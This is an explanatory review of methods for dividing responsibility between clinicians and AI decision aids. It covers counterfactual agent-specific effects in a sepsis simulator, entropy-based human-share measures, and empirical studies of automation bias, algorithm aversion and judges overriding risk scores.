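Triantafyllou and colleagues tried the measure on a sepsis simulator. The simulated patient has four vital signs and a 20% chance of having diabetes. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The clinician accepts or replaces the recommendation. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or goes home before then.

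The clinician was also a program. It chose treatments using the simulator's true probabilities, while the AI used altered ones that overstated the benefit of antibiotics and understated that of vasopressors, so the clinician had reason to override the AI. A single "trust" setting determined how often it did so in every patient state. At a setting of 1, the maximum, it never overrode the AI.

For each trust level, the researchers generated 100 failed treatments and looked for single changes of action, by the AI or the clinician, with a total effect of at least 0.8. They found 9,197 such changes across all trust levels. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI actions with a total effect above 0.8 also had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, a different recommendation would have rescued the patient largely by changing what the clinician did.

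The sample contained only failed treatments, and only changes that would probably have reversed the failure, so the 40% does not apply to AI recommendations in general. Still, it shows that under a but-for test, a recommendation can often get credit for a rescue that the clinician would have carried out.

The average clinician-specific effect fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific version stayed above zero even then. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the measure to infer from past treatment records how much clinicians trust an AI. But they set the level of trust in the simulation and knew exactly how the clinician behaved, so this result is better read as a check that the measure gives sensible values.

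The zero also depends on a modelling choice. In the simulation, a clinician who accepts a recommendation does nothing (a "no-op" action), and the AI's treatment goes ahead. In their framework for trials of decision aids, Wang and Baiocchi (2026, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*) instead assume that a recommendation can affect the patient only through the clinician's decision, so accepting it is a decision like any other.

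If we treat acceptance that way in the example with treatments C and E, a clinician who would have accepted E also gives E in the third world, and the whole 0.60 runs through the clinician. So if a clinician approves everything without reading it, all of the effect runs through the clinician under one convention and none of it does under the other. The "no-op" convention seems to suit a person on the loop, whose silence lets the machine proceed, and Wang and Baiocchi's seems to suit a person in the loop, who must act before anything happens.

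### Dividing the whole effect

In a follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues divide the total effect of an action between the agents and the patient's state. Their main example is another failed treatment in the sepsis simulator, but the action they change is the clinician's. At step 10, the AI recommended antibiotics with ventilation and the clinician accepted. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given antibiotics with vasopressors, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. The effect divides as follows:

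| Route | Effect | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Later choices by the clinician and the AI | 0.374 | 45.6% |
| The patient's state | 0.446 | 54.4% |

For the first figure, the clinician and the AI make the later choices that would have followed the override, but the patient still gets the original treatment at step 10. The second figure measures how much of the override's benefit would disappear if the patient had received the original treatment at step 10 while everyone's later choices stayed as they were after the override.

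The second figure is measured backwards because the two effects do not generally add up to the total when both are measured from what actually happened. In the example with treatments C and E, the clinician's reaction alone adds 0.45, and replacing C with E while the clinician still accepts adds 0.30. These sum to 0.75, which exceeds the total of 0.60 because half the time an override would have kept E from reaching the patient. Measuring E's part backwards gives 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, so the two parts add up to the total.

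We could also start with E's 0.30 and attribute the remaining 0.30 to the clinician's reaction. The clinician's share of the effect would then be half instead of three-quarters, on the same facts. Both divisions account for the whole effect, and nothing in the case favours either one.

Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. An agent joins by making the choices it would have made after the override, while agents who have not yet joined repeat their actual choices. Here the AI's later recommendations account for more of the effect than the clinician's later choices. Unlike Shapley shares, agent-specific effects measured separately need not sum to the total effect. Across 8,728 changes of action from 600 failed treatments, the sum of the clinician-specific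 and AI-specific effects differed from the combined effect by up to 95%.

The same method can show that an agent reacted but its reaction did not affect the outcome. In a second experiment, a language model instructed two carrier programs that delivered coloured objects across a grid. Triantafyllou and colleagues made one carrier pick up a green object when the language model had told it to fetch a pink one. The language model responded with a new instruction, but its share of the effect was zero because it could not act on the grid itself. When they changed the language model's original instruction instead, the total effect was the same, and all of it came through the carrier's response.

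They also suggest using the decomposition to assign blame more precisely. In the sepsis case, a clinician might be expected to foresee how an override would affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would respond to it. If the AI's later responses do not count against the clinician, the clinician receives 73.5% of the blame for the action, which implies that about 0.22 of the 0.82 ran through the AI's later recommendations. The percentage depends on a judgment about what the clinician should have foreseen, and it might well be higher for someone who had worked with the same AI for years.

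### Why data cannot settle the answer

These calculations require knowing how the same patient would have responded to a treatment they never received. Suppose that C and E each save half of all patients. If they save the same half, E would have done nothing for a patient whom C failed, so the effect of giving E is 0. If they save opposite halves, E would certainly have saved that patient, so the effect is 1. The hospital's statistics are identical in both cases, and a randomised trial could not distinguish them either, because no patient gets both treatments at once.

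Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different causal models fit all the data equally well but give different values for it. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that agent-specific effects are non-identifiable without further assumptions. This holds even for the average effect over many cases when the outcome comes more than one step after the action.

A complete record of the case narrows the range of possibilities but may still leave it wide. Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, work through a chain of three yes-or-no events, which we can read as a recommendation of drug A, a prescription of it and an injury. On this reading, clinicians prescribe drug A 60% of the time when the system recommends it and 30% when it does not. The injury occurs in 80% of patients who get the drug and 20% of those who do not. In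 the case under investigation, all three events happened. How likely is it that the patient would have escaped injury if the system had not recommended the drug?

```
P(clinician would have prescribed A anyway)  = 0 to 0.3/0.6  = 0 to 0.5
P(injury would have happened without A)      = 0 to 0.2/0.8  = 0 to 0.25

P(injury without the recommendation)         = 0 to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.25)

= 0 to 0.625
P(no injury without the recommendation)      = 0.375 to 1
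```

The data are consistent with every value between 0.375 and 1, so an expert for the patient could say that the recommendation certainly made the difference, while an expert for the manufacturer could say that it probably did not.

### Noise monotonicity

To get a single number, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity. In their model, each variable has a hidden number that represents chance, and its possible values have an order. Noise monotonicity means that a higher hidden number never moves the variable down that order, whatever the circumstances.

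*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) offers a more intuitive version of the assumption, in which a patient's outcome would have the same rank under either treatment. A patient who did worse than 80% of patients on C would also have done worse than 80% of patients on E. If C and E each save half of all patients, a patient whom C didn't save is in the bottom half, so E wouldn't have saved them either. Under this assumption, the probability that E would have saved that patient is 0, whereas without it the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

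In the chain of recommendation, prescription and injury, a related assumption gives exactly 0.375, the lowest value in the range. It rules out any clinician who would have prescribed drug A unprompted but not on the system's recommendation, and any patient whom the drug would have protected. This may be reasonable, but it favours the manufacturer in such a case. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) similarly assumes that nobody would do the opposite of what the algorithm recommends.

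Noise monotonicity also needs the right order, and many variables have no natural one. There is no obvious reason to rank ventilation above antibiotics, for example. The choice can decide a case, as another invented example shows:

- When the system recommends C, the clinician accepts half the time, prescribes drug V a quarter of the time and prescribes drug W a quarter of the time.
- When it recommends E, the clinician never accepts, and prescribes V and W equally often.
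- V would have saved this patient and W would not.

The system recommended C, the clinician accepted, and the patient died. Whether the order is "accept, V, W" or "accept, W, V", acceptance means the clinician's hidden number was in the lower half of its range. If the system had recommended E, a number in that half would have led to V under the first order, and the patient would have survived. Under the second order, it would have led to W, and the patient would have died anyway. The total effect of recommending E is therefore 1 under the first order and 0 under the second, and we cannot tell from the clinician's past choices which order is right.

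Triantafyllou and colleagues measured this problem in a simulation whose true causal model they knew. In the simulation, six agents move through a network and try to end up evenly spread. Using the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate, although exactly reversing the correct order did fairly little harm. They also gave the method slightly wrong information about the agents' behaviour, and the estimates remained good enough while the error in each agent's probability of moving at random was at most 0.05.

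The researchers did not know the true causal model behind the sepsis simulator, so they chose an order and then repeated the analysis with five others picked at random. The overall patterns were similar, which supports the averages over thousands of actions. But an investigator usually has one patient, whose estimate could change a great deal even if the average barely changed.

The monotonicity assumption can also fail under every order. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) reports tests on artificial mechanisms that depart from monotonicity by varying amounts. A model that allowed for such departures reduced the average squared error by only 0.0008 when the mechanism was monotone, but by 0.84 for the least monotone mechanisms.

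A more cautious approach is to report a range. Zhou and Sun's method gives ranges for both the total effect and the part that runs through an intermediate step, which could be the clinician's decision. In a network of five variables, they found a total effect between 0.200 and 1.000. Assuming monotonicity for both the intermediate steps and the outcome narrowed this to between 0.200 and 0.452.

In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculate ranges for decisions that unfold over many steps, including treatment in a sepsis simulator. The ranges allow for the different causal models that fit the data and for error from limited data. They then search for the smallest number of changed actions that would have achieved a given result even in the worst case. A popular method that commits to one causal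 model often proposed too few changes, particularly in simulated navigation tasks. An investigator who relied on that method might blame a disaster on one bad action when correcting that action would not reliably have prevented the disaster.

Lally and colleagues need two assumptions about how counterfactual outcomes behave even to get useful ranges. Without them, the range for a single step tends to be very wide, often from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty compounds over later steps.

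### Modelling the clinician

Constructing the first imagined world requires knowing what this clinician would have done after a recommendation they never saw, which no hospital log contains. In the sepsis studies this was easy to find out because the clinician was a program with known rules. For a real clinician, someone would have to build a model from many observed reactions to different recommendations for similar patients.

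Such data are scarce. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) describes a model of how people respond to AI advice, but the model is based on the choices of 202 crowdworkers, who took about five seconds over each decision when the advice appeared immediately. People may also react differently to a system once they are used to it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how behaviour changed with repeated use. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that each agent's way of deciding is fixed when they calculate the agent-specific effect, and they leave human behaviour that changes over time to future research.

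The model of the clinician can affect the result as much as the medical facts do. In the example with treatments C and E, suppose the override still works 90% of the time and E still works 30% of the time. Changing only how often the clinician would have overridden E gives these figures:

| Chance that the clinician overrides E | Total effect | Part through the clinician | Clinician's share |
|---|---|---|---|
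| 0% | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.225 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 75% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.675 | 90% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% |

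## What share of a team's decisions comes from the person?

Working out how a clinician would have reacted to a different recommendation requires a model of that clinician. A simpler method needs only a record of the machine's output and the team's subsequent action in many cases. If we can predict every action from the machine's outputs, the person has arguably added nothing. The harder the actions are to predict, the more of them must come from somewhere else, presumably the person.

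Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turned this idea into a measure of comparative human responsibility. The measure is an average over many decisions, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, which apply to one event. Douer and Meyer wanted a figure that engineers could calculate while designing a system.

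### Entropy and the human share

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has less, because we can usually guess the result, and a two-headed coin has none. To calculate it, we multiply the probability of each possible result by its logarithm to base 2, add these up and reverse the sign:

```
entropy of a 90/10 coin = −(0.9 × log2 0.9 + 0.1 × log2 0.1)
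                        = 0.137 + 0.332
                        = 0.47 bits
```

Douer and Meyer's measure compares two entropies:

```
human share = entropy of the team's action, given the machine's outputs
              / entropy of the team's action
```

The denominator is our uncertainty about the action before we see the machine's outputs. The numerator is the average uncertainty that remains after we see them.

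Suppose a machine flags half of all patients for treatment, and the clinician follows it 90% of the time, whether or not it flags the patient. Half of the patients still get treated, so the entropy of the action is 1 bit. Once we know what the machine recommended, 0.47 bits remain, and the clinician's share is 0.47. Other clinicians working with the same machine would score as follows:

| How often the clinician follows the machine | Human share |
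|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

A clinician's share can be much larger than the proportion of the machine's recommendations they override. A clinician who overrides one recommendation in ten has a share of nearly half.

In the full version, the machine's outputs include the data it gathered and its analysis, as well as its recommendation. Douer and Meyer assume that no random noise enters between the machine and the final action, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the person. They often write of responsibility for "outcomes", but in their formula the outcome is the action the team takes, so whether the patient recovers does not affect the score.

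### How ability changes the share

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon to get predictions from it. The weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and one object in five is a target. The operator sees the machine's classification and some separate evidence, such as an optical image when the machine relies on electromagnetic signals, then decides whether to engage. They assumed that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and combines the two sources in the best possible way.

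They describe ability by "sensitivity", a term from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of telling a signal from noise. Sensitivity is the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. At 0, the observer can only guess. With a neutral threshold, a sensitivity of 1 means being right about 69% of the time, and 2.3 means about 87%. For sensitivities between 0.6 and 3, the model gives these results:

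| The machine's sensitivity compared with the person's | Human share |
|---|---|
| More than three times as high | Close to 0% |
| More than twice as high | Below 20% |
| Equal, and both high | 40–60% |
| Equal, and both low | 60–80% |
| Less than a third as high | Close to 100% |

Douer and Meyer attribute the difference between the two equal pairs to how useful the machine is. An accurate machine gives useful information even to an equally accurate operator. An inaccurate machine adds little, so a rational operator relies mostly on their own judgment, even though it is also inaccurate.

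These figures assume that the operator and the machine's designer agree about how bad each kind of error is. If the designer worries more about missed targets, the machine will flag objects on weaker evidence than the operator would want. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is normally below 10%, but it rises to 40–50% if their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, because the operator has good reason to discount even an accurate machine that is set to someone else's priorities. When the operator is three times as sensitive as the machine, a difference in thresholds hardly matters, because the operator mostly ignores the machine even when their thresholds match.

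The model gives the same share whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, because the operator has the same information and the final say in both cases. But this version of the model leaves out time, so it doesn't account for a distracted or slow operator. The two arrangements are equivalent only if the operator always decides in time, which is hard to guarantee on the loop.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". The British and American governments had responded to worries about autonomous weapons by promising human control or human judgment over the use of force. But if the operator's information is much worse than the machine's, a rational operator will approve nearly everything the machine proposes. The operator then has a duty to control the weapon but little influence over it, and may still be blamed. Douer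 and Meyer see a choice between letting such systems run without an operator and limiting the automation. They warn that a compromise between the two could mean employing people simply to satisfy a regulation.

The model supports the claim that having the final say does not guarantee much influence. It gives less support to the idea that a person with a low share has only a token role. In the earlier example, a clinician who follows 99 out of 100 recommendations and overrides the other has a share of 0.08, whether the override saves the patient's life or makes no difference to the patient.

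### What people did in the laboratory

People do not combine evidence perfectly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory quality inspectors. The items were rectangles on a screen, and defective ones tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified each item, and the student then accepted or rejected it.

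Forty per cent of the items were defective. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one. Half of the students saw intact and defective items whose lengths overlapped a lot, which gave them a sensitivity of 1. The other half saw less overlap, which gave them a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked with a weak machine (sensitivity 1) and an accurate one (2.3). They judged 100 items with each machine, the first 50 mainly as practice, and then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

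In a second experiment, 30 other students did the harder version of the task with two accurate machines. One machine's threshold matched the students' incentives. The other flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones, so its red light was right only about half the time.

| Student and machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak machine | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
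| Weak student, accurate machine | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate student, weak machine | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate student, accurate machine | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: matching threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: different threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The second experiment confirmed the model's least obvious prediction, that weak students would take on much more of the decision when an accurate machine's threshold differed from theirs. Across the six rows, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A correlation can be high even when the predictions are consistently off, and here the measured share rose by only about 6 percentage points for every 10 the model predicted. Weak students with an accurate machine whose threshold matched theirs had more than three times their predicted share.

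Those students would have made better decisions by always copying the light. In the first experiment, their decisions had an overall sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability, which fits the finding that the light shifted their thresholds much less than it should have. Here, a larger human share went with worse decisions. Inattention may also have inflated the measured shares, since a student who occasionally clicks at random is harder to predict.

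The students' feelings about their own contribution correlated strongly with the measured shares (0.94), but their opinion of the machine accounted for more of this feeling than their measured share did. They also rated a statement that a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak students gave it 4.3 for the accurate machine, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Douer and Meyer put both sets of answers on a common scale and concluded that people judge themselves and others alike. The raw scores may differ because of the wording, but the students may also have thought that someone can contribute little and still be responsible.

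*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) likewise presents the model both as a standard for rational operators and as a way to predict what operators do. Using it for prediction needs more evidence than these experiments provide. Most of the participants were engineering undergraduates, the task was simple, and they learned at once whether each answer was right, whereas clinicians may wait months to find out or never find out.

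### Unpredictability and judgment

Under this measure, a clinician who ignores both the patient and the machine and flips a coin has a share of 1, because the machine's output does not help us predict the coin. An expert who examines every patient, never looks at the machine and always reaches the same correct answer as the machine has a share of 0, because we can predict the expert's decision exactly from the machine's output. A clinician who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends also has a share of 0, for the same reason.

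The expert's case matters in practice because good decision-makers tend to agree. Suppose half the patients need treatment, and a clinician and a machine are each right 99% of the time and err independently. They will agree about 98% of the time. Even if the clinician never looks at the machine's output, the clinician's share is only 0.14.

This also limits one of the model's general results. Douer and Meyer state that the human share approaches 100% as the person's sensitivity becomes many times greater than the machine's. This holds if the machine becomes useless, but not if the person becomes perfect while the machine stays fairly good. In the first laboratory experiment, an inspector who never looked at the accurate machine's light and never made a mistake would have had a share of only about 55%, because the light would still have predicted much of what the inspector did.

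Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use a finer division that helps explain these results. They split the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four parts: one unique to each source, a redundant part that either source would supply, and a synergistic part that appears only when the two are combined. If the person's and the machine's information together determine the action, Douer and Meyer's human share consists of the person's unique part and the synergistic part, while the redundant part goes to the machine. All of the expert's information is redundant, so the expert's share is 0. It would be 1 if the redundant part went to the person instead.

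Riedl and Rosas also describe evidence that the synergistic part can be large. In an experiment by Riedl and Weidmann, people who had first answered a question wrongly on their own got it right with an AI 17–19% of the time on the easiest questions and 31–38% on the hardest. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Crediting such answers entirely to the person is a convention, much like splitting a joint risk equally between two errors. Reporting all four parts separately would avoid this convention but would require a definition of redundancy. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and Riedl and Rosas say that none is preferable in every case.

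The choice of which machine outputs to include can also change the result. Suppose a clinician reverses the machine's recommendation whenever its displayed confidence is below 70%, which happens in one case in ten. If an analyst looks only at the recommendations, the human share is 0.47. Adding the confidence figures makes every decision predictable, so the share falls to 0. The full formula requires all of the machine's outputs, but a hospital log may not contain them all.

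Douer and Meyer partly answer the coin-flipper objection. Their predictions describe a rational person who makes the best use of the evidence, and such a person would not flip a coin. They also say that the model describes how far a person is involved, without recommending or criticising any arrangement. They claim only that meaningful control requires the person to have *some* causal responsibility. On that reading, a high score does not prove that the person exercised judgment.

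The expert is a harder case for the measure, because the expert scores 0 despite having real control. The expert would have chosen differently if the machine had made a mistake. A clinician who approves everything without reading it also scores 0, and the two can't be told apart from the record until the machine makes a mistake, which takes longer with a better machine. The measure therefore works worst for very accurate machines, which are the main concern of Douer and Meyer's warning about humans in the loop.

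The measure also assumes that people's behaviour is stable. Suppose a clinician follows the machine in every case in January and in 80% of an equal number of cases in February. The monthly shares are 0 and 0.72, which average 0.36. If the hospital pools the two months, the clinician followed the machine 90% of the time, which gives a share of 0.47. Douer and Meyer acknowledge the problem and suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the figure settles, and checking how much it changes when the inputs do.

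Other papers measure different things. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a physician who combines their own information with an AI signal, and it evaluates the pair by the expected cost of its decisions, so a physician who decided by flipping a coin would do badly. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a measure of how much one party's action reduces the options open to another as they move through a shared space.

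In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) measure how much a person contributes to AI-assisted writing. They use a language model to calculate how improbable the finished text is with no prompt, and then how improbable it is given the person's input. The proportional drop is the person's contribution, so the share is larger when the input makes the text more predictable. In two examples from real chat logs, an editing request scored 92.86% and a creative writing request scored 16.14%. When people compared 1,500 pairs of texts whose scores differed by more than 0.1, their choice of which text had more human input matched the scores 95.93% of the time. Xie and colleagues caution that an informational contribution is not the same as creativity or originality.

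### Measuring a single past decision

An average over many decisions cannot show who was responsible for one of them. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore proposed three measures for past events. One is the original human share, calculated from records of repeated decisions over a period when behaviour was stable. The other two measure, for a single decision, how much of the information behind it came from the person and how reasonable the person's action was.

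In their example, an operator works with a warning system that is somewhat more sensitive than the operator is. One case in five involves a real problem. The system issues a warning, but the operator's own reading points strongly the other way:

| Evidence | Probability of a real problem |
|---|---|
| The system's warning alone | 72% |
| The operator's reading alone | 1% |
| Both together | 8% |

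The operator dismisses the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. To find the operator's share of the information, Douer and Meyer compare the combined estimate with each of the separate ones. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and 1 for two that do not overlap at all:

```
operator's share = distance from the system's estimate
                   / (distance from the system's estimate
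                      + distance from the operator's estimate)

                 = 0.583 / (0.583 + 0.158)
                 = 79%
```

The combined estimate is much closer to the operator's, so the operator gets the larger share of the decision, even though the operator is generally the less sensitive of the two.

For reasonableness, they compare the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one available. A correct decision is worth 10 points, a false alarm costs 10 and a missed problem costs 20. The calculation uses the combined probability of 8%:

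```
dismissing the warning:  0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10    =  7.6
acting on the warning:   0.08 × 10    + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action − value of the best action)
```

Dismissing the warning was the best action, so it scores 1, and acting on the warning would have scored almost 0. The operator supplied most of the information and the result was bad, but the decision was fully reasonable. Eight in every hundred such decisions will turn out badly.

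Separating contribution from reasonableness in this way avoids much of the trouble with the average measure. But the reasonableness score has a technical flaw: it depends on the units of the payoffs. If we divide every payoff in the example by 10, the operator faces the same choice with the same odds, but acting on the warning scores 0.20. If we divide them by 100, it scores 0.85. An investigator could make a poor decision look nearly reasonable by choosing larger units.

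The operator's share of the information has a different weakness because its formula assumes that the operator combined the two sources in the best possible way, which nobody can observe. An operator who never saw the warning would also have dismissed the case, and the formula would still assign that operator a 79% share.

Douer and Meyer suggest that their measures could help with cases like the one at the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive and the joint heads of its equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether those resignations were justified, since fraud warnings are so often false. They would start from the system's rates of true and false alarms and the employees' ability to detect fraud without the system. An investigator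 would also need to know what the employees saw at the time, and how likely they were to see the same thing with an honest trader and with a dishonest one.

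## Why do people act differently on the same machine output?

Clinicians often disagree about a case before any machine is involved. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and vasopressors. As a group, physicians working without AI picked an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 options. People also differ in how they read a machine's output, how far they trust it, what else they know and which mistakes they most want to avoid.

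### Reading a probability

Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease. After looking at an X-ray, a radiologist puts this patient's chance of having it at 20%. The machine puts it at 60%. The radiologist could combine the two figures in several ways:

| What the radiologist does with the machine's 60% | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20% |
| Averages the two figures | 40% |
| Adopts it | 60% |
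| Treats it as independent evidence | 77% |

The last estimate is the highest because both figures are above the starting point of 10%, so each counts as evidence of disease. Combining them this way is correct if the radiologist and the machine picked up on different things, but if both reacted to the same shadow on the image, it counts the shadow twice. The radiologist cannot tell from the percentage alone which of these happened. If the hospital's rule is to order a scan whenever the estimate passes 50%, two of these four radiologists would order one.

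In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's estimates. When the AI was within 20 points of the true figure, seeing its estimate reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When the AI was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their error grew by 16.8 points. Yu and colleagues concluded that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, even though those in the study had seen examples of the AI's predictions in training.

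The direction of the AI's error mattered too. Estimates that were 20 to 40 points too high increased the radiologists' error by 2.9 points, but estimates that were 20 to 40 points too low reduced it by 2.7. Perhaps the radiologists' own estimates tended to be too high, so a low figure made them more accurate. Yu and colleagues caution that their study cannot establish the mechanism.

### Too much reliance and too little

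Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

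A wrong answer probably lowered the scores of doctors who read it by more than that average. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, and only for doctors who consulted ChatGPT, those doctors lost about 40 points on those cases (14 × 2 ÷ 0.7).

Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians can also do much better than the advice they get. The researchers deliberately chose cases that their AI handled badly. Always following its single recommended treatment would have led, 31.8% of the time, to the choice an expert panel judged best. Physicians who saw the recommendation made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

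The physicians who saw the AI's recommended treatment chose it in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen it. They were no more likely to follow a good recommendation than a poor one. But when the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, one step away in fluids or vasopressors, which was much more likely to be the best choice than treatments further away. A hospital log would record such a decision as an override, although the recommendation may well have shaped it.

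The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than one's own judgment. A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, appeared to show this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

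However, the physicians may have lacked practice in prompting the model rather than trust in it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with the clinician's and comment on the differences. Scores rose from 75% without AI to between 82% and 85% with it, which was not significantly different from the AI's score alone. At least part of the earlier shortfall therefore seems to have come from how the physicians and the model worked together.

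The same group of people can rely on a machine too much and too little. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own. They switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one in 110 of 171 decisions, and kept a correct answer when the AI's was wrong in 31 of 48. In both situations, they made the wrong choice about a third of the time. Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

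### Information the machine lacks

Overriding an accurate machine makes sense if the person has relevant information that the machine lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested how often this was the case among about 60 bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. The judges saw information that the algorithm did not use, such as signs of mental illness or a description of the charges.

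Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for releasing more people. They counted it as misconduct if a released defendant failed to appear in court or was arrested for a new crime. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the behavior of defendants whom more lenient judges released.

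Of the judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. So Douer and Meyer's measure would presumably give both groups about the same share of responsibility for the decisions, even though one group contributed knowledge and the other mostly noise.

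### The cost of each kind of error

Two clinicians can agree completely about a patient's risk and still make different decisions. A clinician who wants to minimise the expected cost of errors should treat whenever the probability of disease is above a threshold:

```
threshold = cost of treating a healthy patient
            / (cost of treating a healthy patient + cost of missing the disease)
```

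Two clinicians can understand the same machine output correctly and act differently because they weigh errors differently. A clinician who thinks missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient will treat when the risk is above 10%. One who thinks the two errors are equally bad will treat only when it is above 50%. If the machine's estimate is 30%, the first will treat and the second will not.

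In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found this kind of disagreement in Virginia, where courts used risk scores to identify nonviolent offenders who could safely avoid prison or jail. The scores influenced judges. Defendants who scored just low enough for a recommendation to avoid incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it. But fewer than half of the defendants who received that recommendation avoided incarceration.

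Judges departed from the scores most systematically for young defendants. Young people get higher risk scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the 2024 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac call such departures "suggestive of alternative objectives". Counting them all as prediction errors would therefore make judges seem worse at predicting than they are.

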